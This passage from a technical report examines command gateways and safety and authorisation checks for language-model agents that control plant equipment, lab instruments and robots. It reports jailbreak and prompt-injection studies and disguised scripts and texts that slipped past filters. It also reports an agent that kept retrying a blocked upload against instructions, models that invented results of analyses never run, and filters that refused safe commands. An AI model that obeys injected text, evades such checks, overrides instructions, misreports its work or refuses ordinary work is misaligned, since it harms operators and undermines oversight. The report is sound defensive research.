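The three successes without the state came from random variation between answers to identical prompts. Even with the state, Llama refused 94 percent of the commands, whether or not they were safe.

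Overall accuracy can hide this failure. Given only the commands from 50 cases, Mistral 7B allowed everything and was right in the 17 safe cases, while Mistral Small refused everything and was right in the 33 unsafe ones. A buyer who hears that a filter is 66 percent accurate should therefore ask for its accuracy on safe and unsafe commands separately.

A conventional program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules had defined the correct answers, so this result shows only that the information was sufficient. Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, supplied clean, current state values, and did not run any of the commands on equipment. The models were small by 2026 standards, so larger ones may do better when given the state values.

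A filter that predicts the result of a command must also predict far enough ahead. If it predicted only one minute ahead, it would allow the five-minute order from 7 m³, because the level would be 8 m³ after one minute. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for judging actions that language models recommend in industrial plants, though it reports no scores for any model. In this framework, the plant's own profile fixes how far ahead the check must predict, and the system under evaluation cannot shorten this period.

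An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a different command. "Fill to 8 m³" is safe at any starting level, provided the controller measures the level and closes the valve. The gateway then only needs to check that the target is in range, and the controller makes the decision that depends on the state, using a reading that is milliseconds old.

### Gateways in vehicles

Cars need gateways because the entertainment system connects to phones and the internet, while other networks in the same car carry commands for the steering and brakes. The car's computers commonly exchange messages over a CAN bus, a shared set of wires. Each message has an identifier that indicates its content, but the basic protocol doesn't verify who sent it. A gateway between the networks can pass the car's speed to a display while blocking steering commands that come from the entertainment system.

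*Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025) describes such a gateway in a 2020 model of the electric car. The entertainment unit's normal software could send only messages whose identifiers were on an allowlist, but the researchers could choose the content of those messages. In the terms used for the tank, the allowlist checked message type but not value.

The researchers nevertheless gained control of physical functions. Electrek's (2025) list of the flaws includes improper filtering of traffic between the car's CAN buses. According to Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025), the researchers could operate the horn, windows, mirrors and locks, and turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. They did not control the throttle or brakes, but this doesn't prove that the gateway protected those systems, since other features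 of the car may have done so.

Whether a steering command is safe also depends on the vehicle's state. A parking assistant has to turn the wheel at walking pace, but the same command is dangerous on a motorway. A gateway could allow the command only below a certain speed, provided the entertainment system cannot forge the speed reading.

### The Boeing 787 dispute

A gateway with the right rules can still fail if an attacker takes over the software that applies them. In August 2019, Ruben Santamarta of the security firm IOActive claimed that this was possible on the Boeing 787. *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (Santamarta, 2019) describes three data networks on the aircraft. An open network serves passenger entertainment and outside links, an intermediate one serves secure equipment that is not critical to safety, and a third connects the avionics, the electronics that operate the aircraft. Filters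 control the traffic between the networks.

Before the aircraft entered service, eWeek's *Boeing Dreamliner Could be Hacker Target* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered its existing rules inadequate for this kind of design. A Boeing official called the agency's wording misleading.

Santamarta found firmware for part of the separating equipment on a publicly accessible Boeing server. He argued that flaws in the firmware would let a remote attacker take over the equipment and reach the avionics network. Boeing replied that it and its partners had tested the scenarios in laboratories and on an aircraft, and that existing defences prevented them. It also said that IOActive had examined only one part of the network. The FAA said it was satisfied with the assessment but would not disclose details of the protections, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Boeing 787 jet entertainment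 system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says* (2019).

According to Santamarta, Boeing and Honeywell, which made the equipment, confirmed that the flaws were in the current code. Boeing did not consider them exploitable, because it could not reproduce the attacks and said protections added during compilation blocked them. IOActive found no such protections in the version it had. Boeing did not reveal which version it had tested and declined IOActive's offer to help with the tests.

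Santamarta did not demonstrate an attack on an aircraft. He acknowledged in Dark Reading's *Boeing 787 On-Board Network Vulnerable to Remote Hacking, Researcher Says* (2019) that he did not know what an attacker could do after reaching the avionics network, where equipment might reject unsigned software. Boeing and the FAA did not publish tests that outsiders could check. Santamarta recalled in a post on Reversemode (2022) that IOActive had asked for independent verification. The public evidence supports the claim that the code had flaws, but does not show whether anyone could have used them to endanger a flight.

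The dispute also gives a reason to keep gateways simple. Each additional check requires more code to interpret messages from the less trusted side, and that code may contain flaws. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyze completely therefore conflicts with the wish to check everything.

### What filtering costs

Filters sometimes refuse safe commands. In tests by Taukoor and colleagues, Mistral Small refused all 49 commands labelled harmless when given only their text, and 18 when also given the rules. The labels assumed normal conditions, such as closed guards, so a few refusals might be justified under other conditions. But if a filter refuses a third of an operator's ordinary commands, the operator will look for a way around it.

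A refusal can also cause harm. If the gateway blocks an order to close the inlet valve, the tank may overflow. The owner could let closing orders through whatever the water level, at the risk that the tank runs low. A heating system in January has no similarly safe command to exempt, because too little heat and too much are both dangerous. Some systems adjust a command instead of refusing it, for instance by shortening five minutes of flow to two.

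The gateway can also let a command pass and raise an alarm. Graham and colleagues list an alert that is triggered the first time anyone writes to a particular device over Modbus. This avoids blocking legitimate commands, but staff learn of a command only after it has reached the machine. They would have a few minutes to react if the command went to the tank, but a robot arm could already have hit someone.

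Checks take time as well. Comparing a number with a limit delays a message very little, but a simulation or a language model might take ten seconds. At full flow, a closing order that arrives ten seconds late lets in about 170 extra litres. The tank can hold this, but a machine that needs corrections every few milliseconds cannot tolerate such a delay. Slow checks therefore belong between the agent and the controller, not in the loop between the controller and the valve.

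The rules also need updating when the plant changes. If an engineer rearranges the controller's program so that register 40 holds a pump speed, the gateway will keep applying water-level limits to it. If the owner installs an 8 m³ tank, a rule that allows 9 m³ will permit an overflow. Misra and colleagues warn that incorrect constraints or incomplete procedures in a plant's profile can produce misleading verdicts, and they want people to review the profile under controlled conditions. The gateway's rules are also control software, so anyone who can edit them can reprogram the agent's limits.

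A gateway can't filter commands that reach the controller by another route, such as a supplier's modem, a forgotten radio link or an engineer's laptop. It also can't check the content of encrypted messages unless it can decrypt them. An attacker may also replace the gateway's own software. In 2015, researchers did this to the chip between a Jeep's entertainment system and its driving network.

An owner can check for routes around the gateway by switching it off while the plant is in a safe condition. If the agent can still read the tank's level, either another route exists or the gateway forwards everything when it loses power.

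## Checking a language-model agent's commands before they reach hardware

A Modbus gateway has to interpret only a few kinds of message, but a language-model agent in a laboratory may submit a whole program that sets lasers, voltages and timings. A check has to establish what that program will do before it runs. Several laboratories described such checks in 2026. The checks use ordinary code between the agent's tool calls and the instruments, so the equipment's safety doesn't depend on the model following its instructions.

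### Why an instruction is not a restriction

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its prompt, the text that the model receives along with its task. The tank's owner could write "never set a target above 9 m³". This makes a command for 12 m³ less likely, because the model generates each tool call from its whole input, which includes this sentence, the operator's request and the sensor readings. But the model may still produce that command if it confuses two units or follows a line in a maintenance log. The agent program will then send it, since no code checks the target against the limit.

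A restriction needs code that checks each command against it and drops any that fail. In the designs described here, this code is deterministic, so the same command in the same circumstances always gets the same verdict. An agent can't get a forbidden command through by repeating it, but it can still look for a different command that the code wrongly allows.

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a harmless case in which an agent disobeyed an instruction but a software restriction still worked. The agent wrote recipes for a coating machine. The control software blocked three uploads because it was set to local operation. The agent kept checking whether the setting had changed, although its instructions told it to stop, and the uploads remained blocked.

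In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend enforcing limits on travel, speed and exposure in the firmware or the control system where possible, and otherwise in the code of the agent's tools. A limit inside a tool applies only to calls that go through that tool, so a script that opens its own connection to a motor bypasses it. A gateway in front of the control system would stop the script as well. Du and colleagues recommend giving agents a dedicated gateway that is read-only by default and allows writes only to named channels.

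### The same rules in a prompt and in code

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, compared the two kinds of limit. APEXA is an agent system at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron in Illinois where a particle accelerator produces intense X-rays. It mainly analyses data but can also move motors. Before its server sends a motor command, five checks run in code:

- The target must lie within a set range of travel.
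- The limit switches, which detect that a motor has reached the end of its travel, must permit the move.
- A single move may cover at most half of the range.
- The speed must stay within bounds.
- A jog, or continuous movement without a fixed end point, may last only a set time.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios that should all end in a refusal, including contradictory commands and an injected order to ignore all limits. They tried each scenario on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, once with the safety rules in a prompt of about 700 tokens and once with the rules in code:

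| Type of scenario | Dangerous commands with rules in the prompt | Dangerous commands with rules in code |
|---|---|---|
| Single move over more than half the range | 9 | 0 |
| Target outside the range | 4 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 0 |
| Rapid moves of several motors | 1 | 0 |
| All other types | 0 | 0 |
| Total in 200 trials | 15 | 0 |

With the prompt alone, about one trial in 13 produced a dangerous command, and all four models produced at least one. Of the 15 dangerous commands, only one involved prompt injection. Nine were moves that were too large, perhaps because the limit of half the range is a local convention and such a move does not look dangerous in itself.

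The zero follows from the way the server works, and anyone can reproduce it without running a language model. It shows that the code works in these scenarios. The 15 comes from a single pass and would vary if the researchers repeated it. Both tests used a simulated motor controller. Every scenario called for a refusal, so a server that refused all commands would also have scored zero, and the test does not show how much useful work the checks prevent. None of the five checks, as Tripathi and colleagues describe them, compares the positions of two motors, so two moves that are each within limits could still cause a collision.

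The response an agent receives partly determines what happens after a refusal. In PhysKit, a system for physics experiments described in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), a gate rejects any proposal with a missing or out-of-range setting, and the agent can correct it before using any instrument time. The gate never fills in a default. If an order to open the tank's valve gave no duration, such a gate would reject the order rather than assume one. Still, the agent may not find a permitted way to do its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which tested similar gates on airline tasks in a software benchmark, claims a guarantee only for the blocked action, not for the task's success.

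### A gate for programs that the agent writes

APEXA's agent moves motors by calling existing tools. At Duke University, an agent writes new control programs. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to operate a trapped-ion experiment, in which electric fields hold charged particles in a vacuum while lasers cool and measure them. ARTIQ is the software that times the lasers and voltages. The agent connects only to a program called the safety filter, which handles each script as follows:

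1. The agent writes a script in Python and submits it as a tool call.
2. A syntax check breaks the script into its grammatical parts and compares them with a list of forbidden constructs, such as those that run commands on the host computer.
3. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script with software models in place of the devices. It records every hardware operation the script would perform, such as setting a frequency, an amplitude or a voltage.
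4. The filter compares each operation with the limits that the operator has set for that device. A single value outside its limits blocks the whole script.
5. If every value passes, the filter issues a token, a digital permit for this one call.
6. The filter uses up the token and forwards the call to the control system.

Suppose operation i in the simulation sets device dᵢ to the value vᵢ. The filter approves the script only if L(dᵢ) ≤ vᵢ ≤ U(dᵢ) for every i, where L and U are the operator's lower and upper limits. The filter checks the values the script would send to the devices, however it computes them. If a loop raises a voltage in a thousand small steps, the trace contains all thousand voltages, and the filter blocks the script if the last one is above the limit.

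Each token is valid only for the exact contents of the call, so the agent can't get one script approved and run another. A hash can be used to identify those contents. It is a short number computed from a text, and in practice it changes whenever any character in the text changes. If the filter approves a script that sets the tank's target to 8 m³ and someone changes the 8 to 12, the hash no longer matches and the token is void. The filter also accepts each token only once, so nobody can copy a token and reuse it.

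Single-use tokens do not limit how often a script runs, however, because the filter stores the hash of each approved script and issues a fresh token, without another simulation, if the agent submits an identical script again. This suits the ion trap, where the limits apply to each operation separately. In the tank, every run of a script that opens the valve adds more water, so a gate there would also have to check the current level, as a gateway does.

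Wang and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the stored approvals. If the operator lowers the tank's limit from 9 to 7 m³, an earlier approval for a target of 8 m³ remains valid until the operator deletes it. The researchers chose not to repeat every simulation after each change because it would take too long during routine tuning.

The filter requires a token from a person for some operations, such as switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions, which loses them all and forces a full reload. Instruments that the simulator cannot model, such as an external waveform generator, also need a token. A person can make a token valid for several runs and can revoke it at any time. InstrMCP, the system in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), requires human approval more often. In its laboratory version, a person approves the agent's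 changes to instrument settings in a dialog box. Whether that person understands and wants the action is a question of authorisation.

The Duke laboratory keeps its most hazardous equipment away from the agent. The filter blocks any script that operates the valve letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has a power supply outside the ARTIQ system, and the agent has no interface to it. The second arrangement is safer because it works even if the filter contains a mistake.

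### Attacking the gate

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on a separate apparatus at the University of Maryland, with the real control hardware running but no ions in the trap. They used 1,932 scripts, written by hand or by a language model, and predicted the filter's response to each. They also ran about 250 further tests on internal interfaces, such as those that handle tokens.

The filter blocked every intended action that exceeded a limit, whether the script set the value directly, expressed it in the device's internal units, placed it in a recorded sequence of pulses or built it up in a loop. Attempts to use a token twice, transfer it to another tool or use it in two simultaneous calls all failed. The filter also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set, a measurement missing from APEXA's test.

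The filter wrongly refused none of the 631 scripts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its deterministic rules. But a deterministic rule that is too strict would refuse the same legitimate script every time, so the result also depends on how well the limits and the list of forbidden constructs fit this laboratory's work. Even if the scripts were a random sample of that work, the true rate of false refusals could be as high as about 0.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

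The word "intended" also limits the main result. It covers what a script openly asks the devices to do, and some scripts that disguised an operation did get through. The researchers designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes or reads misleading text, and they used hostile scripts to find where its protection ends. They found three remaining gaps:

- The syntax check is incomplete, because a general-purpose programming language offers endless ways to write the same operation.
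- The simulation differs from the hardware for some advanced device functions, so the recorded trace can be wrong.
- A separate software tool can run a submitted file outside the review. The researchers left this path open for efficiency and plan to close it.

The last gap is the most serious in principle, because it breaks Anderson's requirement that a monitor must always be invoked.

Wang and colleagues classify many other approvals as the operator's responsibility. If the operator sets a limit too high, or sets none on the combined power of several channels that feed one laser beam, the filter can't correct this. That division of responsibility is reasonable, but it means the test results apply only to a well-configured filter. The paper is also inconsistent about commands to devices the operator has not listed. In the design description, the filter blocks these commands and calls for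 a person, but in the table of boundaries, they pass. Another laboratory should test this behaviour before relying on it.

### What simulation cannot certify

A simulated run shows one sequence of events, but a script may do different things depending on what it measures. Suppose a script reads the tank's level and opens the valve fully for five minutes if the level is above 6 m³, because its author reversed the comparison. If the simulator always reports 3 m³, the valve never opens in the simulation and the trace shows nothing wrong. In the plant, with the tank at 7 m³, the same script causes an overflow.

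The Duke simulator's model of the photon counter always returns zero, so the filter checks only the branch that follows from zero. Checking every branch soon becomes impractical. A script with 20 yes-or-no measurements has up to 2²⁰ paths, about a million, and simulating them at one second each would take 12 days. If a measurement determines how many times a loop repeats, the number of paths has no fixed upper limit, and no general method can tell whether such a loop will stop.

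The filter's check is therefore reliable only for scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements. The syntax check rejects scripts that recognisably break this condition but may miss disguised ones. The laboratory's calibration scripts meet the condition because they fix every operation in advance. After each run, the agent reads the results and writes the next script, which goes through the same checks. The experiment can adapt between runs, but the agent can't write programs that must react to a measurement within nanoseconds.

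Simulating commands before sending them is most useful when nobody can intervene later. In December 2025 the Perseverance rover on Mars drove along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so an operator on Earth could not have stopped a bad drive in time. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* says that engineers first ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. The rover then drove 210 metres, and 246 metres two days later. Two successful drives cannot show how often the replica would miss an error.

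A simulation also contains its authors' mistakes about the machine. In the emulator that Penkov and colleagues used, one command opened a valve fully, while on the real machine it left the valve nearly closed. They also found that the configuration file swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. The emulator used the same file, so recipes that selected the wrong gas ran without raising an error. The researchers corrected the labels before any recipe reached the real chamber, but the safety software could not have detected the mistake.

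### The same interlocks for agent and operator

The coating machine avoids the problem of branches by checking actions while the recipe runs. Its control software applies interlock rules to each command as it goes to the hardware, so it only has to check the actions the recipe actually reaches, whatever measurements led to them. Commands from the operator's panels take the same route, so a rule that stops an operator also stops the agent, and the laboratory does not have to maintain a second set of rules. One drawback is that a refusal can interrupt a process halfway.

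Four other mechanisms restrict the agent before a command gets that far. The agent server starts only with a particular software licence. Each agent has a key for one of three access levels. The lowest level provides 12 tools for reading, the next adds four for handling recipes, and the highest adds one for commanding devices directly. The installation can limit the access level of all keys, and the control software checks every incoming command against its key. In the study, the agent could submit recipes but could not command devices directly.

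The mirror system has produced real coatings, but Penkov and colleagues did not test these barriers against deliberate attack and do not claim that the barriers would withstand one. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. APEXA's checks have faced adversarial scenarios, but only with a simulated controller. Neither study therefore shows how well its protections would resist an attacker on a working machine.

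The mirror experiments show more clearly what such protections miss. The agent had to deposit 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. Its first recipe passed validation without a warning but produced pairs about 20 percent too thick, because the carbon built up faster than the laboratory's records indicated. In an earlier run, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine ran the entire recipe on an empty holder. The software could not detect either problem because it has no model of the deposition process and no sensor for the glass.

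Measurements afterwards revealed both errors. Once the agent had the measured thicknesses, its next two recipes came within 2.3 and 0.8 percent of the target. Correcting errors after measurement works when a failed attempt wastes only a piece of glass and a few hours, but it cannot prevent an injury caused by the first failure.

Giving an agent the same interlocks as the operator can also leave a gap, because operators can look into a chamber and apply rules that nobody has programmed. In this laboratory, the limits on layer thickness, run time and how fast the power may rise are written policy that the operator applies. An unsupervised agent would have such a policy only as an instruction in its prompt.

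### Refusals and lost commands in ordinary work

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) reports how often checks intervened during an agent's ordinary work in a Toronto chemistry laboratory, which attack tests don't show. The agent chose which samples to send to an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. The software refused or deferred 12 of its 465 tool calls, or 2.6 percent.

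Of the 12 refusals, one stopped the agent from using the instrument before the researcher had enabled it. The agent then posted its request for the researcher to review. The other 11 refusals concerned duplicate requests, conflicts with another session and a full queue. The agent never requested an unapproved measurement method, so the campaign did not test the check that would have blocked one. The checks did not assess chemistry, so they would have allowed a hazardous experiment within the approved settings.

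The limits were easier to change than the design intended. The researcher had approved at most 20 measurements but wanted 30 about 20 minutes later. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly to the database, bypassing the approval step. The software then enforced it as if it had been approved. The person in charge wanted this change, but anyone else able to write to that record could have done the same.

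Even a permitted command may not have the effect the agent expects. On the coating machine, a successful reply means only that the software has accepted a request. Penkov and colleagues found that the software silently discarded one form of command, so a power supply stayed off when the caller had good reason to think it was on. They recommend reading the machine's state after each command. Tripathi and colleagues saw models describe results, including tables and file sizes, from analyses that had never run. APEXA now withholds an answer if the model's text contains a tool call but no tool has run.

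A lost connection creates a similar uncertainty, because the command may have been carried out before the reply was lost. After a failure, the coating machine's software resends only read requests. For the tank, repeating "fill to 8 m³" is harmless, but repeating "open fully for two minutes" could add an extra 2 m³.

### Allowlists and denylists for agent-written code

The Duke syntax check uses a denylist, which blocks listed constructs and allows everything else. If its maintainers miss one way of writing a forbidden operation, an attacker can use it to get past the check. Wang and colleagues plan to replace the denylist with an allowlist of constructs that the rest of the filter can simulate and check. The syntax check would then reject code that uses any other construct, even if the code was harmless.

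Their data suggest that the change would disrupt little legitimate work. Every legitimate calibration script called devices directly by name, while every evasion that the filter approved used some indirect form, so a rule allowing only direct calls would have separated the two groups completely. However, the rule would be based on the same scripts used to test it, and the agent's next experiment may need a construct that none of the 631 scripts contained. If one new script in 50 needed a construct the rule didn't allow and the agent wrote 100 scripts a day, a person would have to review two a day. If one in five did, the reviewer would have 20 a day and might start allowing whatever constructs the agent used.

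An allowlist doesn't correct an inaccurate simulator or stop commands from bypassing the gate. It could exclude scripts that branch on measurements, but this would also exclude any legitimate ones.

A laboratory can also give the agent a language with fewer commands. Recipes for the coating machine consist of commands such as loop, wait and set, so the language works as an allowlist. The validator still has to interpret each recipe as the machine does. Penkov and colleagues found that their validator did not check the names of power-supply settings, so a wrong name caused an error only during the run. It also parsed some punctuation in comments as commands.

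For routine work, Du and colleagues prefer giving the agent still less freedom. They suggest a tool that takes an image at a given location, in which tested code controls the motors and shutter. The agent supplies only a few numbers, each of which can be limited to a fixed range. *EAA* (2026) describes an agent system for analysing materials that combines this approach with general programming. The system's instrument tools check that their inputs are within range. Its tools for running Python or system commands require human approval by default and can run in a container, an environment with restricted access to files and the network.

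An agent with fixed tools can do only what someone has programmed in advance. When its operator asked for something faster, the Duke agent replaced its own 80-millisecond cooling sequence with one that took 19 milliseconds, and it had to be free to write new code to do this. An agent that only fills a tank doesn't need that freedom, so its owner can give it a single tool that accepts one number between 2 and 9.

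## Authorisation: safe commands that the operator did not want

An unauthorised person can misuse even a tool that accepts only one number between 2 and 9. Suppose the tank also has an outlet valve, which the controller opens at a permitted rate whenever the level is above the target. The tank holds 8 m³ of water for the next day's production. A stranger tells the agent by e-mail to empty it, and the agent lowers the target to 5 m³ and, ten minutes later, to 2 m³. Every range and rate check passes and nothing overflows, but the factory is 6 m³ short of the water it needs the next day.

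A safety check compares a command with the limits of the equipment. An authorisation check compares it with what someone entitled to give orders has requested. The two can disagree:

| | Requested by the operator | Requested by a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Fill to 8 m³ | Drain to 2 m³ |
| Unsafe | Fill to 12 m³, by mistake | Fill to 12 m³ |

A safety check stops the commands in the lower row, and an authorisation check stops those in the right-hand column. Anderson's matrix of permissions is a coarse authorisation check, since it records that the agent may write the target level. It can't stop the order to drain the tank, because that order comes from the agent.

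In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) formally define the gap between safe and authorised actions. Let S(s, a) equal 1 if action a is safe in state s, and let Π(s, t) be the set of actions that the operator's current task authorises in state s at time t. A plan hijacks the task if the robot can execute it, S equals 1 for every action in it, and at least one action lies outside Π.

Many of the harms people fear from robots can come from commands that are physically safe but that the operator did not want. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines 18 categories of harm, drawn from safety standards, incident reports and Asimov's laws. Only six cover dangerous movements, such as collisions and excessive force. The rest include secretly recording a private scene, uploading private audio and entering a restricted area, all of which a robot can do at walking pace without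 touching anyone.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. In the example, the stranger has no connection to the tank's controller and no password for it, but the agent has both, so the stranger only needs the agent to read a message. The gateway lets the resulting command through because its sender check identifies the agent but not the stranger who wanted the command sent.

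A conventional program usually keeps instructions apart from data. If a program that archives maintenance logs reads the sentence "drain the tank", it stores the sentence like any other. A language model reads the log and the operator's request together, and training makes it more likely to favour the request but does not guarantee that it will. Any agent that reads text from outsiders and can command a machine is therefore a potential confused deputy, and prompt injection is how an attacker would exploit it.

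### Robots and homes under outside control

Early experiments on robots mostly concerned jailbreaks, in which the person giving instructions gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) built RoboPAIR, an automated search that rewrites a harmful request until the robot's model complies. They tested it on a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner and a commercial robot dog that used GPT-3.5, often with a 100% success rate.

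*BadRobot* (2024) reports an average success rate of about 25 percent for plain harmful requests and between 65 and 83 percent for its own three attacks. Jailbreaks written for chatbots succeeded less often than the plain requests, at 14 percent or less, because the models then tended to drop their role as robots.

An authorisation check helps against a jailbreak only if the person giving the instructions has no right to order the action. If an authorised operator uses a jailbreak to make a robot do something dangerous, the safety check has to stop it.

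Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, studied attackers who need only a user's e-mail address and never interact with the agent directly. They sent calendar invitations, e-mails and shared documents to users of Google's Gemini assistants. When the user later asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up, the assistant also read the attacker's text. In 14 demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts, the results included opening windows, switching on a boiler and turning lights on and off.

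A window that opens on command is working as intended, and a range check would not block the command. Whether opening it is dangerous depends on who wants it open and when. Nassi and colleagues rated the effect on safety as severe because a burglar could climb in.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that detect injected text. It also called the attack techniques theoretical, although the researchers had filmed all 14 demonstrations. Nassi and colleagues estimate that combining defences they propose would lower the risk of the window attack from critical to medium and the risk of the boiler attack from high to low. They rescored the attacks without rerunning them against the defences.

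One proposed defence is to run the model with and without the outside text and ask the user whenever the resulting actions differ. If the tank agent chooses a target of 8 m³ without the stranger's e-mail and 2 m³ with it, the e-mail has influenced its choice. But a truthful report of a leak would also change the target, so the comparison doesn't show whether the influence is legitimate.

### Tests in 2026

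*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) measured how five models responded to text that a simulated robot picked up from its surroundings. The robot had to go to one zone, and an attack succeeded if the robot went to another. The test treated neither zone as dangerous, so it measured loss of authorisation rather than loss of safety.

Dorzhiev ran three kinds of attack 100 times on each of five models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and a Gemma model with about 4 billion followed the attacker every time. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters always resisted one kind of attack and always followed the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest model, followed one kind in 61 percent of runs. An owner therefore can't assume that a larger model is safer, although five models are too few to separate the effects of size and training.

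Dorzhiev also put a filter in front of the model, with a list of suspicious phrases and patterns and a second language model to judge doubtful cases. It stopped all the known attacks and none of 20 harmless commands, but 58 of 570 disguised attempts (10.2 percent) got through. This average is misleading because all 58 came from two of the 19 disguised texts, which succeeded in 30 and 28 of their 30 trials. An attacker who finds such a text can expect it to work nearly every time. The second model never examined these 58 attempts because the phrase list had already passed them as harmless.

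In a third set of trials, false distance readings made DeepSeek-V4-Flash stop or turn every time. Authorisation gives little protection against false readings. If a false reading of 3 m³ leads the tank agent to add water, the agent is still doing what the operator asked.

An agent can also pass the attacker's instructions to other agents. In the simulated robot team of *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a steered robot could pass unwanted actions to teammates that had received no injected text, sometimes while still completing its own task. Giving each robot a separate call to the model reduced the spread, but specially written text could still reach the other robots through their shared memory.

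Much of this evidence comes from simulation, as the attacks listed in the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) also show. This limits the evidence on authorisation less than the evidence on collisions, because a robot that chooses the wrong destination has made an authorisation error even in simulation.

### What RoboGuard's safety check leaves out

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a safety filter for robots with language-model planners. Its developers gave it general rules, such as not harming anyone and respecting privacy. A language model that does not receive the user's messages combines these rules with a map of the robot's surroundings and writes specific constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, if a person is standing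 in region 2, it writes a constraint that the robot must not go there. A conventional program then checks the planner's proposed plan against the constraints and replaces the plan if it violates any of them.

Without the filter, RoboPAIR made the robot's planner produce unsafe plans in 92.3 percent of simulated trials. The filter reduced this to 2.3 percent, or 5.2 percent when the attacker could see the filter's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without the filter. With the filter on, it succeeded on none, and the robot still completed all ten safe tasks.

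Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints. But a language model writes the constraints, and the remaining failures occurred when it omitted one, for example by not identifying a hammer as a possible weapon. When the model did not reason step by step before writing the constraints, the rate of unsafe plans in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent.

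RoboGuard doesn't record who requested what. If a stranger redirects a delivery to another room along a clear corridor, the plan harms nobody and breaks no privacy rule, so the filter would probably approve it. Adding "obey only the operator" to the rules wouldn't help, because the model that writes the constraints doesn't receive the messages and so cannot identify where an order came from.

### Asking a model whether a request is authorised

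In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simulated front-door lock to test whether the agent's own model, which sees the messages, can judge if a request is authorised. One agent controlled the lock, and another asked it to open the door, sometimes adding an unsupported claim, such as that a resident was at home. The request was authorised only if it met seven conditions. For example, the requesting agent needed a valid permit, a sensor had to have confirmed a resident's presence within the last 30 seconds, and the house could not be in holiday mode.

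The researchers used four families of open-weight models, two of them with and without extended reasoning, and compared several ways to apply the conditions. The figures are averages over the six configurations:

| Check | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87% | 1% |
| One-line rule to confirm that the resident is at home | 91% | 4% |
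| All seven conditions in the prompt | 25% | 17% |
| Separate language model as checker | 18% | 9% |
| Conventional program | 0% | 0% |

The one-line rule failed because the model could accept the other agent's claim instead of checking the sensor. One model, Mistral Small, unlocked the door in 2 of 60 cases when given the bare request and no rule. When the same request came with a claim of permission, it unlocked the door in 53 of 60 cases and mostly stopped reading the sensor data.

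In 177 of the 183 wrongful unlockings with all seven conditions in the prompt, the model had read the data that should have led it to refuse. Many errors involved values that nearly matched, such as a name with a different capital letter or a reading one or two seconds too old. A human guard might excuse some of these. But the models also accepted 14 percent of the requests in which a value was plainly different, which is too many for a lock.

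The conventional program compares the sender's verified identity, the requested action and the stored state with the conditions. It never reads the message, so a false claim in it can't influence the decision. In a further test with five sets of rules for locks, a garage entry, a siren and a camera, the program rejected all 682 unauthorised requests and passed all 150 authorised ones, taking about a millisecond for each. These tests ended at a message inbox, with no real lock attached. They show that the program applies its rules correctly, but do not assess whether the rules are the right ones.

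### AuthGuard-R and the signed mission

The door's rules stay the same from one day to the next, but the tank's operator may want 8 m³ today and 3 m³ tomorrow. An authorisation check for such work needs a record of the current request that the agent can't alter. AuthGuard-R provides one in the form of a signed mission:

1. A program turns the operator's request into a structured mission. This lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a value that the system uses only once.
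2. The operator checks the mission and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and any change to the mission makes it invalid.
3. The language model proposes an action.
4. Another program puts the action into a standard form with separate fields for its type, object, destination and numerical values. It also records where each value came from. If an essential field is missing or ambiguous, it rejects the action and doesn't guess.
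5. The authorisation gate verifies the signature, the expiry time, the nonce and the robot's identity, and checks whether the action falls within the mission.
6. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is safe in the current state. The controller receives the action only if both gates accept it.

The operator might sign a mission that allows this agent to set this tank's target between 6 and 8 m³ until 18:00. The stranger's order for 2 m³ is within the equipment's limits but outside the mission, so the authorisation gate rejects it. The gate doesn't have to detect that the e-mail is an attack, so rewording the e-mail doesn't help the stranger.

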